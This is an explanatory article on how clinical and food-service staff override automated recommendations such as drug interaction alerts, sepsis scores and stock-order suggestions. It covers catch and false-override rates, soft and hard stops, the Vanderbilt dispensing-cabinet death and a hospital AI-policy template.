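# Human override of automated recommendations in clinical and food service workplaces

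## What staff review and what counts as an override

An automated recommendation is an action, score, alert or plan that software proposes and staff can in principle accept, change or reject. It may be a hospital alert that two drugs interact, or the number of boxes of chicken a restaurant should order for Thursday. Staff override a recommendation when they change or reject it. Software is sometimes wrong, and staff sometimes reject correct recommendations, so an organisation that uses these systems has to decide who may override them, when staff must do so, and how to check afterwards whether the decision was sound.

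Researchers have studied these questions far more in clinical work than in food service. Medical journals publish experiments, computer log analyses and user interviews, whereas most public descriptions of restaurant software come from the companies that sell it.

### Systems in clinical work

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or advice about a particular patient. Its most familiar form is the drug alert. When a prescriber selects a medicine that could interact with another one the patient takes, a message describes the interaction and its possible harm. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message often also recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. Other drug alerts concern allergies, age, dose and kidney function.

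Sepsis and deterioration scores are calculated without anyone ordering them. The software uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record to estimate the chance that a patient is getting worse or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the estimate passes a set threshold, and they then examine the patient or start treatment. The estimate can conflict with what a clinician finds at the bedside, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* treats over-reliance on the software in that situation as a critical concern.

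Dietitians at Mount Sinai, a large health system in New York City, start the day by checking patients' malnutrition scores in software called MUST-Plus. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes the software, which uses 53 inputs and produces new predictions daily. Besculides, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 of the dietitians who use it for *Implementing a Machine Learning Screening Tool for Malnutrition*. After checking the scores, the dietitians decide whom to see first by risk and by location in the building, read the chart, then question and examine the patient and record their findings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each hospital chooses its own cut-off to suit its staffing. Across five Mount Sinai hospitals, the cut-offs ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, so a patient scoring 0.50 would be a priority at one hospital but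 not at another.

The software in this case recommends seeing the patient early, and a dietitian overrides it by leaving the patient for later. If she sees the patient early and finds no malnutrition, the prediction was wrong, but she has not overridden the recommendation. Some of the dietitians wanted more freedom to use their judgement instead of seeing everyone with a high score.

Nurse rostering software uses the number of patients on a ward and how ill they are to estimate how many nurses it will need, and proposes who should work when. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026 and found that 59% used staffing and acuity algorithms and 66% used predictive risk alerts. Only 38% felt safe overriding the AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*.

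### Systems in food service

Much restaurant software starts from a sales forecast. Crunchtime's *Boost Restaurant Performance*, a vendor's page, describes a forecast of sales and guest numbers that drives the suggested stock order, alongside recommendations on what to prepare every 15 minutes and how many hours to schedule for each role. In one example, expected rain may cut dine-in trade by 18%, and the manager receives a suggestion to lower the forecast and cut two hours of labour from the evening shift. Editing the forecast can therefore change several other figures. Some products also produce a finished roster. Restaurant365 (2026) announced a tool that drafts a full week's schedule in one click, within labour rules and employees' available hours.

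Drive-through voice ordering turns a customer's speech into an order, and the crew can take over the conversation. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* describes a widely shared failure in August 2025, when Taco Bell's system glitched as a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water. Not every takeover is an override. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* cites a trade magazine's 2026 study in which mystery shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, and the software completed 40% of orders without an employee. In the other orders, an employee may have corrected a wrong item, or may only have answered a guest who wanted to speak to a person. The sample also seems small, since Intouch Insight's *drive thru trends* (2026) reports 120 voice orders at three brands.

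Temperature monitoring uses a simpler rule. Sensors record the temperature of refrigerators or hot food, and software compares each reading with a critical limit, the value beyond which food may be unsafe and staff must take corrective action. When a reading passes the limit, the software sends an alert, which may propose that staff hold the food, reheat it or throw it away.

Hospital kitchens also use a check that resembles a drug alert. Before a tray goes to the ward, software compares the dishes with the patient's diet order and recorded allergies and flags conflicts, such as a milk pudding for a patient with a milk allergy. A catering worker who dismisses such a flag can injure a patient, and the dietitian or nurse who could judge it properly may be on another floor.

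### One drug alert, from order to outcome

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined alerts in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital. Suppose a doctor there orders 750 mg of levofloxacin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. The software checks the order against a database of prescribing rules, which an outside company supplies and updates every week. If a rule on kidney function applies, a line of warning text appears before the doctor confirms the order.

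This alert is passive, so the doctor can carry on without responding. An active alert, or pop-up, interrupts the user until they click a button or give a reason. In both cases the doctor can change the dose, drop the drug or go ahead. Over eleven months, 374,133 medication orders in the department set off 39,286 alerts, about one for every ten orders. Of these alerts, 421 concerned kidney function and this dose of levofloxacin.

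A doctor who confirms the order unchanged has overridden the alert. Park and colleagues also counted it as an override when a doctor removed the order after the warning appeared, then entered the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. If the log stops at the removal, this doctor appears to have followed the alert. The researchers found many such re-orders once they read the patients' records.

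A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse separately judged whether the override was right in each sampled case, using details such as age, weight and blood tests of kidney function. If the patient's kidneys were working well, the warning was wrong and the doctor had good reason to override it, but if they were failing, the drug could accumulate and cause harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, reports that the drug combinations prescribers wrongly let through despite interaction alerts raised the risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, toxic effects on the heart and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin.

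### One stock order, from count to delivery

Crunchtime's *Recommended Order Overview* gives the basic formula for a suggested order, such as one for burger patties, as "need" minus "have." Need may be based on expected consumption or on par, a target stock level. To calculate "have," Crunchtime's *Recommended Order Formula* starts with the quantity on hand, subtracts what customers have already ordered, and allows for earlier orders that should arrive before the new one.

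Take an invented case. A restaurant needs 90 boxes. It holds 38, owes 6 to customers and expects 18 from an earlier order:

suggested order = 90 − (38 − 6 + 18) = 40

The manager accepts the recommended order of 40 or types another number. In the days after the delivery, the kitchen runs short, throws food away or has about the right amount, but no panel reviews whether 40 was the correct figure.

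### Ignoring, correcting and switching off

Staff override a recommendation when they notice it and decide against it, whereas someone who never read the warning has ignored it. Logs of passive alerts cannot distinguish the two, because the order stays unchanged either way, and a definition like that of Park and colleagues includes both. Even a click to dismiss an alert is weak evidence that someone considered it. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose, and one explained that the subject of the alert was not a priority just then. A hospital that wants fewer ignored alerts should look at their timing and volume, while considered rejections are a reason to review the rule or the clinician's reasoning.

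Correcting the input data changes the recommendation without rejecting it. Many ordering systems calculate the stock on hand. COGS-Well's *Order by Item*, another vendor's help page, describes a system that starts from the last count, adds deliveries, adjusts for transfers, and subtracts recorded waste and the usage implied by sales and recipes. If staff throw food away without recording it, the stock figure is too high and the suggested order too low. In the patty example, suppose a recount finds 43 boxes where the software had 38. The manager enters 43, the suggestion falls to 35, and the manager accepts it, so there has been no override. Dietitians at Mount Sinai have the same problem when somebody mistypes an entry in a patient's record. Besculides and colleagues list data-entry errors among the causes of inaccurate scores, and the remedy is to correct the entry.

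Some inputs are opinions, though, and these are harder to distinguish from overrides. Compeat's *Suggest Orders by Historical Sales* describes a field for projected sales. If average weekly sales are $20,000 and the manager enters $30,000, every suggested quantity rises by half. A manager who enters $30,000 because of a festival next weekend is supplying information, but one who enters it because the suggestions seem low is overriding the whole order. The log will still show that the manager accepted every line. Oracle's *Creating an Order Using Suggested Order Quantity* describes a more visible method, changing the suggested quantities directly by a percentage.

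An override applies to one recommendation, while switching the system off prevents all later ones from appearing. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of studies on patient monitors, reports that some staff with too many false alarms ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled deterioration, and that in some cases staff deliberately disabled or avoided them. McDonald's switched off a system on a larger scale in 2024, when it pulled voice ordering from more than 100 restaurants, according to Entrepreneur. Partial shutoffs are also common, and 49% of nurses in the Black Book poll used workarounds to reduce alerts. Suppressed alerts can't be counted as overrides, so the override count can fall because staff are suppressing more alerts.

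### Why 40 to 35 is harder to classify

Many ordering systems let staff edit the suggested quantity by hand. The vendor QSROnline, for example, documents this for its suggested orders. Suppose the patty manager leaves the stock count alone and changes the suggested order from 40 to 35. This is an override under the definition above because the manager changed the recommendation. The supplier receives the same order as it did after the recount, but a report that compares only suggested and final quantities would count the manual edit and miss the recount.

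The size of a change also makes overrides hard to count. A doctor who dismisses an alert rejects it outright, while a manager who cuts a suggested quantity from 40 to 35 keeps seven-eighths of it. A strict count treats that cut the same as a cut to zero, or a change to 36 because the supplier ships in cases of twelve. A looser count requires someone to choose a tolerance. Clinical work has in-between cases too, such as a doctor who lowers a dose by less than the alert advised. Rosters are harder still, because if a manager moves one shift in a week's schedule, a firm could record one overridden roster or one overridden shift among a hundred accepted ones.

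It can also be hard to tell whether the suggestion or the manager's edit was better. The suggestion would have brought stock to 90 boxes, and the edit brings it to 85. If customers want 87, the suggestion leaves three boxes over and the edit leaves the kitchen two short. The manager came closer, but an unhappy customer may cost more than a spare box. The sales record won't always show the shortfall, because a kitchen that sells out at 85 has no record of the customers who would have bought two more. For the drug alert, reviewers can at least check the patient's chart.

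### Four outcomes and two rates

Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the recommendation was judged right and whether staff followed it. The numbers in brackets are counts of the alerts that the reviewers in Seoul placed in each cell.

| | Staff followed it | Staff overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct acceptance (13) | False override (15) |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Missed error (8) | Catch (340) |

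The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override:

catch rate = catches ÷ (catches + missed errors) = 340 ÷ 348, or about 98%

The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that staff override:

false override rate = false overrides ÷ (false overrides + correct acceptances) = 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%

Readers need both rates, because doctors who rejected every alert without reading it would have a perfect catch rate but a false override rate of 100%. The plain override rate, 92.9% in this sample, cannot distinguish such doctors from careful ones who receive many bad alerts.

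These figures should not be generalized far, because Park and colleagues studied 382 instances of just 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, only 28 of those instances were right, and the reviewers, who judged the doctors' responses independently, agreed only fairly well. In six further cases the reviewers could not judge the response because passive alerts do not record doctors' reasons.

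Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. It lowers the catch rate. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis in the *International AI Safety Report*. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* separates commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which the user misses a problem when no alert appears. Of the two, only commission errors appear in the table, because an omission error involves no recommendation to classify.

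Alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones, tends to raise the false override rate. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two explanations. One is overload, in which people lack the time or attention to sort useful alerts from useless ones, and the other is desensitisation, in which a familiar alert gradually loses its effect. Among 112 primary care clinicians, acceptance of reminders was lower where clinicians received more of them per visit and where more were repeats, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This pattern fits overload better than desensitisation.

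## How software allows, delays or blocks an override

Some software lets staff override a recommendation by carrying on with their work, and some doesn't allow overrides at all. Other software requires a click, a written reason or a colleague's approval. Each extra step gives staff another chance to notice their own mistakes, but it also takes time, whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

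### Passive advice

The kidney warning in Seoul was passive advice, because doctors could continue without responding to it. The log of such a system shows only that the warning appeared and what the doctor finally ordered.

When passive advice fails, it is usually because a busy user missed it. But a wrong message barely interrupts the user, so this design suits advice that is often wrong or matters little. A note that a cheaper brand is available can sit at the edge of the screen, but a warning about a penicillin allergy needs to be harder to miss.

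### Soft stops

A soft stop is a warning that staff can override, but only after responding to it. It usually opens a window with buttons to cancel the order, change it or go ahead. The log includes the user's choice, but not whether they read the warning.

Soft stops can change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the user. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also found a benefit. One exception was a study in which surgical site infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. If the alert caused the rise, overriding it would have been better for some patients.

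### Soft stops that require a reason

Some soft stops also prompt the user to give a reason for overriding. The prompt may make a doctor reconsider, and the hospital can use the reasons when it audits overrides.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined this design at two hospitals in Riyadh. A doctor who overrode an alert there had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. Over two and a half years the system produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For 37.7% of the overrides, the menu entry was "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.3% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. So about four in five overrides had no usable reason. Doctors typed a comment for fewer than one override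 in 200, and 68% of the comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

The number of alerts probably explains much of this. For inpatients, the system produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. A doctor ordering 9 mg of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, had to combine tablets of different strengths and could receive several duplicate-drug alerts while doing so.

A doctor who enters a poor reason for an override may still have made the right decision. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. That figure doesn't represent the hospitals' overrides as a whole, because duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 in the sample. The pharmacists approved 32 of the 37 duplicate-drug overrides, but only 16 of 37 overrides of new drug allergy alerts. A hospital can't tell from an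 entry like "CCCC" why a doctor dismissed one of those allergy alerts.

Requiring staff to give a reason for each override may also discourage overrides they ought to make. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that when clinicians have to document disagreement with the software, following it can feel safer than using their own judgement. Modi infers this from clinicians' incentives and does not measure it. If Modi is right, requiring a reason would lead staff to override fewer wrong recommendations as well as fewer correct ones.

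It helps if software requires a fact that someone can check before it allows an override. Patients with arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them, though some cancer patients do need daily doses. The American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* therefore recommends that ordering systems require a suitable cancer diagnosis for a daily order. The University of Wisconsin's *ISMP Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals Template* (2024) lists a check on daily methotrexate orders as a "hard stop", but if a prescriber can pass such a check alone by entering a diagnosis, it is a demanding soft stop.

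Other hospitals make overriding an alert take more effort by requiring a password, instead of asking a question. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. A password can show who overrode an alert, but it doesn't record the reason.

### Approval by a second person

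Under this design the user sees that the order is on hold and who can release it. In an example on the American Pharmacists Association's page, the sales register halts each sale of oral methotrexate until a pharmacist acknowledges the stop, so that every customer collecting the drug goes over the prescription with a pharmacist. The log can record who asked, who approved and how long the approval took. The organisation must decide whose approval counts.

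Requiring a second person to approve an override can fail in two ways. The second person may be busy or on another floor while the patient waits. They may also approve without looking because they trust the first person, in which case the log shows two checks when only one was made.

A hospital kitchen could use this design for allergy flags, so that the catering worker cannot release the tray until a dietitian or nurse approves it. That delay is reasonable for an allergy, but if the kitchen applied the same rule to every recorded dislike, lunches would go cold while staff waited for approval.

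### Hard stops

A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass alone. The mildest form requires a second person's approval. In the strictest form, nobody can release the order within the software, so the user must change it or find another route. The user sees that the order has failed, and the log records the unfinished attempt.

An absolute hard stop prevents all overrides. This reduces the false override rate to zero, as intended, but it also reduces the catch rate to zero because staff have to follow wrong recommendations too. A manager who looks only at the override rate could mistake the lack of overrides for perfect agreement. Staff who still think the order is necessary may phone the pharmacy or choose a similar drug, and the alert log may not show either action. This design makes sense only when the recommendation is almost never wrong, or when following a wrong one does little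 harm.

### A trial of a near-hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial in 2010 that tested how much a stronger block changes prescribing. They chose warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the researchers built a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

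The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to this block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not, within ten minutes, reorder the drug that triggered the alert. Clinicians facing the near-hard stop gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

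By this measure, the block worked about four times as well as the usual practice, but the university's institutional review board, which oversees research ethics, ended the trial after about six months. Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical.

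At the control group's rate, clinicians in the near-hard-stop group would have given the desired response to about 26 of their 194 alerts. They gave it to 111, about 85 more. Four patients had delays, or roughly one known delay for every 21 extra desired responses. These figures aren't enough to judge whether the benefit outweighed the delays, because they don't include how many patients would have bled if their doctors had gone ahead.

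The measure was also weak because it counted giving up on a necessary antibiotic as a success, just like avoiding a dangerous combination. Some patients need both drugs, and Strom gave the example of patients with HIV. The ten-minute window was short compared with the 48 hours over which Park and colleagues looked for re-orders in Seoul.

Clinicians could override the near-hard stop, but patients still waited for treatment. A hospital that makes overrides difficult needs to look for patients who went without treatment, because counting overrides will not identify them. When the results came out, pharmacists at two Penn hospitals were instead calling clinicians who ordered both drugs.

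### Overrides on dispensing cabinets

Hospitals also use the word "override" in a different sense, for a function of automated dispensing cabinets, which are computer-controlled drug stores on wards. Nurses normally select medicines from a patient's profile after a pharmacist has checked the order. The override function lets them take a drug before that check so that treatment can start quickly in an emergency.

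In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used a drug cabinet's override function and gave a patient the wrong drug, which killed her. *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, reconstructs the events. The patient was awake and alert, and asked for something to calm her before a scan because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The cabinet's records show the order at 2:47 pm and the pharmacy's approval at 2:49. At 2:59 the nurse used the override to take vecuronium, which no doctor had ordered for this patient. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

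The nurse could not find Versed in the patient's profile because the profile listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. According to University of Florida (2022), she then opened the override search, typed "VE" and clicked on the first drug that appeared. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that she recalled that she was talking to a new colleague about another task while she typed.

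The nurse overrode a safeguard, not a recommendation. The cabinet had given no advice to reject, so the case does not belong in an override rate or a catch rate. It does show how people come to bypass a working check. The right drug had been available for ten minutes, but it seemed to the nurse to be missing from the profile. The hospital had also had technical problems with its cabinets that year, although its medication safety officer testified that these had ended weeks earlier. Staff who get used to working around a faulty check may continue after it is fixed.

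The cabinet displayed a warning that vecuronium was for urgent orders. Patient Safety Solutions considers this too vague and would have used a prompt asking the nurse to confirm that the patient was on a ventilator or about to be. She could have answered from what she knew of the patient, who was breathing normally and waiting for a scan.

ISMP, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has since published guidance on which drugs nurses should be able to take by override. Its best practices for 2020–2021 restrict the list to drugs that patients may need in an emergency:

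- antidotes, rescue drugs and reversal agents
- life-sustaining drugs
- comfort medicines, such as those for acute pain or severe nausea

ISMP recommends that hospitals require an order, which may be verbal, before anyone removes a drug, and check overrides afterwards. Vanderbilt decided to take vecuronium off its override list. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still covers cabinet overrides and the accidental use of paralysing drugs.

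In the Vanderbilt case, requiring a longer search term would have helped more than requiring an order. The nurse thought she was taking Versed and had an order for it, so an order requirement would have stopped her only if the cabinet compared the order with the drug she selected. A five-letter search would have been more effective because "VERSE" does not match vecuronium. ISMP has recommended at least five letters since 2019. *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Omnicell and BD Pyxis have added five-letter searches to their cabinets, but hospitals have to opt in.

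### What staff need to see in order to disagree

A doctor who sees only "high risk of sepsis" can examine the patient, but cannot tell whether the software relied on an old blood test. Staff need to know something about how the software reached a recommendation to judge whether it fits the patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes what such an account should contain. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version dated 6 January. It explains which decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The guidance is not binding, and it concerns how makers design and describe their products more than how hospitals use them.

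Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. Under the fourth, it must be intended to let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions for obtaining it and requirements for data quality
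- a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested it, including any groups of patients for whom its accuracy is untested or varies widely

The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and identify anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input. In one FDA example, software uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease. It points out limitations such as the number of days without step data. A doctor who sees that half the days are missing has good reason to set the suggestion aside.

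This guidance covers inputs and known limits but does not ask for a confidence score. If a malnutrition risk score is well calibrated, about half the patients who score 0.50 are malnourished. A dietitian can't tell from the score alone whether the developers tested the software on patients like this one, or whether somebody mistyped the patient's weight, so she also needs to see the test results and the inputs.

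Too much information can also hinder users, so the FDA advises software makers to present the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives only one suggestion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Staff who doubt that suggestion have to think of alternatives themselves.

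In an emergency, a clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, and notes that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a medical device for this reason, and because it gives a specific diagnosis. Drug interaction notices can fall outside the device definition. Regulation does not give nurses more time, so a hospital that uses such an alarm still has to decide what they can check in a few minutes.

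### Equivalent controls in food service

Restaurants can use the same range of controls. The examples that follow are illustrations and do not come from studies.

An editable order quantity is a form of passive advice. The system can store both the suggested and the final number, but it will not record the reason for a change unless the firm adds a field for it. Nothing stops a manager from accidentally ordering 350 boxes instead of 35. A chain could add a soft stop for any change above a quarter of the suggested amount, and require an area manager's approval above a certain cost. If it sets these limits too low, managers will click through the warnings as doctors do.

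A locked roster works like approval by a second person, because the shift manager can see the roster but has to ask an area manager to change it. This protects staff from last-minute changes and the firm from unplanned overtime. But if a cook calls in sick at five o'clock and the area manager doesn't answer, the shift manager will probably phone another cook and leave the roster as it is. The roster will then show a shift that the first cook never worked, and the firm may use it to plan the next one.

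In a drive-through, the crew can override the voice system by taking over the order. Only some handovers to the crew are overrides, so a useful log would record whether the crew, the customer or the software started each one. The crew can catch a mistake during the order only if someone is listening, and at busy times they may not notice it until the customer reaches the window.

Hospital kitchens must also allow for emergencies. Suppose the software blocks fruit juice for a patient with diabetes because her diet order limits sugar. If her blood sugar falls dangerously low, she needs the juice at once, and a hard stop could delay treatment as the near-hard stop did in Philadelphia. The hospital could keep juice in the ward refrigerator so a nurse can get it without the kitchen's approval, just as a dispensing cabinet keeps antidotes available by override.

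## Who may override, and who answers for the result

Software settings determine what staff can do, while the hospital's rules determine what they are allowed to do and who takes the blame if a patient is harmed. A nurse who can take juice from the ward refrigerator may still hesitate if she thinks the hospital will discipline her for it. The settings and the rules can also conflict, as when a nurse can close a sepsis alert with one click but the hospital's sepsis protocol still requires her to start treatment.

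### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a shift a few years ago when he was helping in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and while Hart listened to the crew's report, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

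When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

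Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that it uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not to replace it. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been right, since a patient on dialysis can have sepsis and still be unsuited to the standard treatment. Hart objected to the treatment, which came from the protocol. The nurse in charge had also ordered it, so he had to defy a colleague as well as reject an automated recommendation. The dispute ended well because a doctor happened to overhear it.

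Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that she had followed a software alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient. Beebe could depart from it with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing, although this carried a risk of infection and added to his bill, and he turned out not to have sepsis.

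Beebe could override the alert, but she had to find and persuade a doctor and risk her own record. Drawing blood took a few minutes and kept her within the rules. If the alert had come without a protocol, she could have read it, looked at the patient and moved on.

The same hospital later gave Beebe alerts with too few rules for responding to them. In 2023 UC Davis began a trial of the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts, and Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers. She often followed up alarms and found no problem. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. A nurse who doesn't know how soon she must respond can't tell whether leaving an alert for later is sensible or breaks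 the rules.

Hospitals that want nurses to use their judgement therefore have to review the protocol as well as the alert. A sepsis protocol could list kidney failure as a reason to withhold fluids until a doctor has seen the patient. Hart would then have been following the protocol when he refused.

### What the Kansas template covers

The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit research and education organisation in Topeka, has published a model policy, the *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), which hospitals can adapt by ticking boxes and filling in job titles. The template has no legal force. Its optional module on predictive alerts includes a clause that lets clinicians reject any AI alert or recommendation "without penalty" and without giving a written reason. In its guide to completing the form, the *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), KHI recommends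 that most hospitals adopt this clause.

The policy can apply to nearly everyone in the building, including students, volunteers and agency nurses, who may miss the hospital's usual induction. It can also cover many kinds of software, from sepsis models inside the patient record to tools for staffing and supplies. The override clause is narrower, applying to clinical decision support and protecting "clinicians", a word missing from the list of definitions in KHI's template. The word probably includes a dietitian who decides that a patient with a high malnutrition score can wait, but probably not a catering worker who holds back a tray after noticing a milk pudding on it. A hospital should therefore add the catering worker's job title to the clause.

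The gap is larger for rosters. KHI places staff scheduling software in a moderate-risk tier, for tools that shape decisions but do not directly affect patient care. Yet if a roster leaves an intensive care unit one nurse short, patients there get less care. Staff must treat the software's output as a draft, and someone must check its quality, but no clause lets a nurse or ward manager override a roster without penalty. The tier is also meant for scheduling tools that use no patient-level data, which may exclude software that factors in how ill each patient is. For borderline cases, KHI advises choosing the higher tier, where a licensed clinician has to review every output.

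Under the template's clause, any clinician can override an alert, but the chief medical officer, the hospital's most senior doctor, must approve any change to the alert threshold. This division is sensible because a nurse who rejects one alert affects one patient, while someone who raises the threshold may hide hundreds of later alerts from colleagues. KHI advises hospitals not to leave the review of thresholds to IT staff or the vendor. The chief medical officer can also suspend a tool immediately if it endangers patients.

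None of these powers clearly extends to the treatment protocol attached to an alert. A hospital could comply with the override clause and still require nurses to give fluids to every flagged patient. KHI warns in its guide that workflows that penalise overrides, even implicitly, undermine clinical judgement. A rule like the one Beebe described would go against that advice, but nurses need the exception written into the protocol.

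### Whom to call, and how soon they must answer

The template has a blank for the person staff should contact when software seems wrong, and suggests the charge nurse, then the chief medical officer. KHI recommends naming a role instead of a department, so that staff know whom to call.

This suggested route would not have helped Hart, because the charge nurse had given him the instruction and a hospital's chief medical officer is unlikely to be available to settle an argument over one patient's fluids. The list should include the doctor treating the patient, and staff should be free to skip anyone already part of the dispute.

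The space for the contact does not include a time limit. KHI does set deadlines for AI-related events that may have harmed a patient. Staff must file a report immediately, and the chief nursing officer must hear of the event within an hour. Those deadlines start after something has gone wrong, but a disagreement about a patient with dangerously low blood pressure has to end within minutes.

A hospital could write a rule such as this one:

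- A nurse may withhold a treatment step that she believes would injure the patient.
- She tells the charge nurse and the treating doctor at once.
- The doctor decides within ten minutes.
- If the doctor does not answer, she calls the hospital's emergency response team.

The ten-minute limit is only an example, and the right limit depends on how quickly delay harms the patient. Some limit is necessary because withholding treatment is also risky. If the woman in Henderson had needed fluids, a long argument could have killed her.

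### When nobody with authority is on shift

The person named in the policy may be asleep at three in the morning, and in a small rural hospital one manager may hold several of the named roles. KHI's template has a space for a deputy beside each role, and KHI asks small hospitals to identify backups for critical functions. The template's alert module also includes a review of whether the hospital has enough night staff to respond to alerts. KHI points out that developers often calibrate sepsis and deterioration alerts on the assumption that staff will respond as quickly as they do in larger, better-staffed hospitals.

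These measures cover absence in general, but not what a night nurse should do when neither the named person nor the deputy answers the phone. A policy can solve this by giving temporary authority to the most senior clinician present, limited to reversible actions. Holding fluids for ten minutes is reversible because the nurse can still start them, but fluid in a patient's lungs is hard to remove.

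Reversibility alone cannot decide every case, because a patient with sepsis can deteriorate while treatment waits. For Beebe's patient, the reversible choice would have been to wait and watch, but the blood test carried little risk and could have revealed a deadly infection. A hospital should decide how to handle such cases in advance, alert by alert, while doctors have time to discuss them.

The workplace should also test its contact list. A manager could phone the listed contacts on a Sunday night and note who answers and how long it takes. An unanswered call does much less harm in a test than during a dispute over a patient.

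### Written reasons and protection from discipline

Under the Kansas clause, clinicians don't have to give a reason for an override. This avoids thousands of entries like "CCCC" and the paperwork that Modi thinks discourages disagreement. But the chief medical officer, who reviews override patterns under the same module, may see that nurses reject half of all sepsis alerts but not know why.

A short note can protect the person who overrides a recommendation. If Hart had written "dialysis catheter, fluids withheld, doctor informed," anyone who later questioned his decision could have seen what he knew at the time. A hospital could make such a note optional for most alerts and expect one only when staff withhold urgent treatment.

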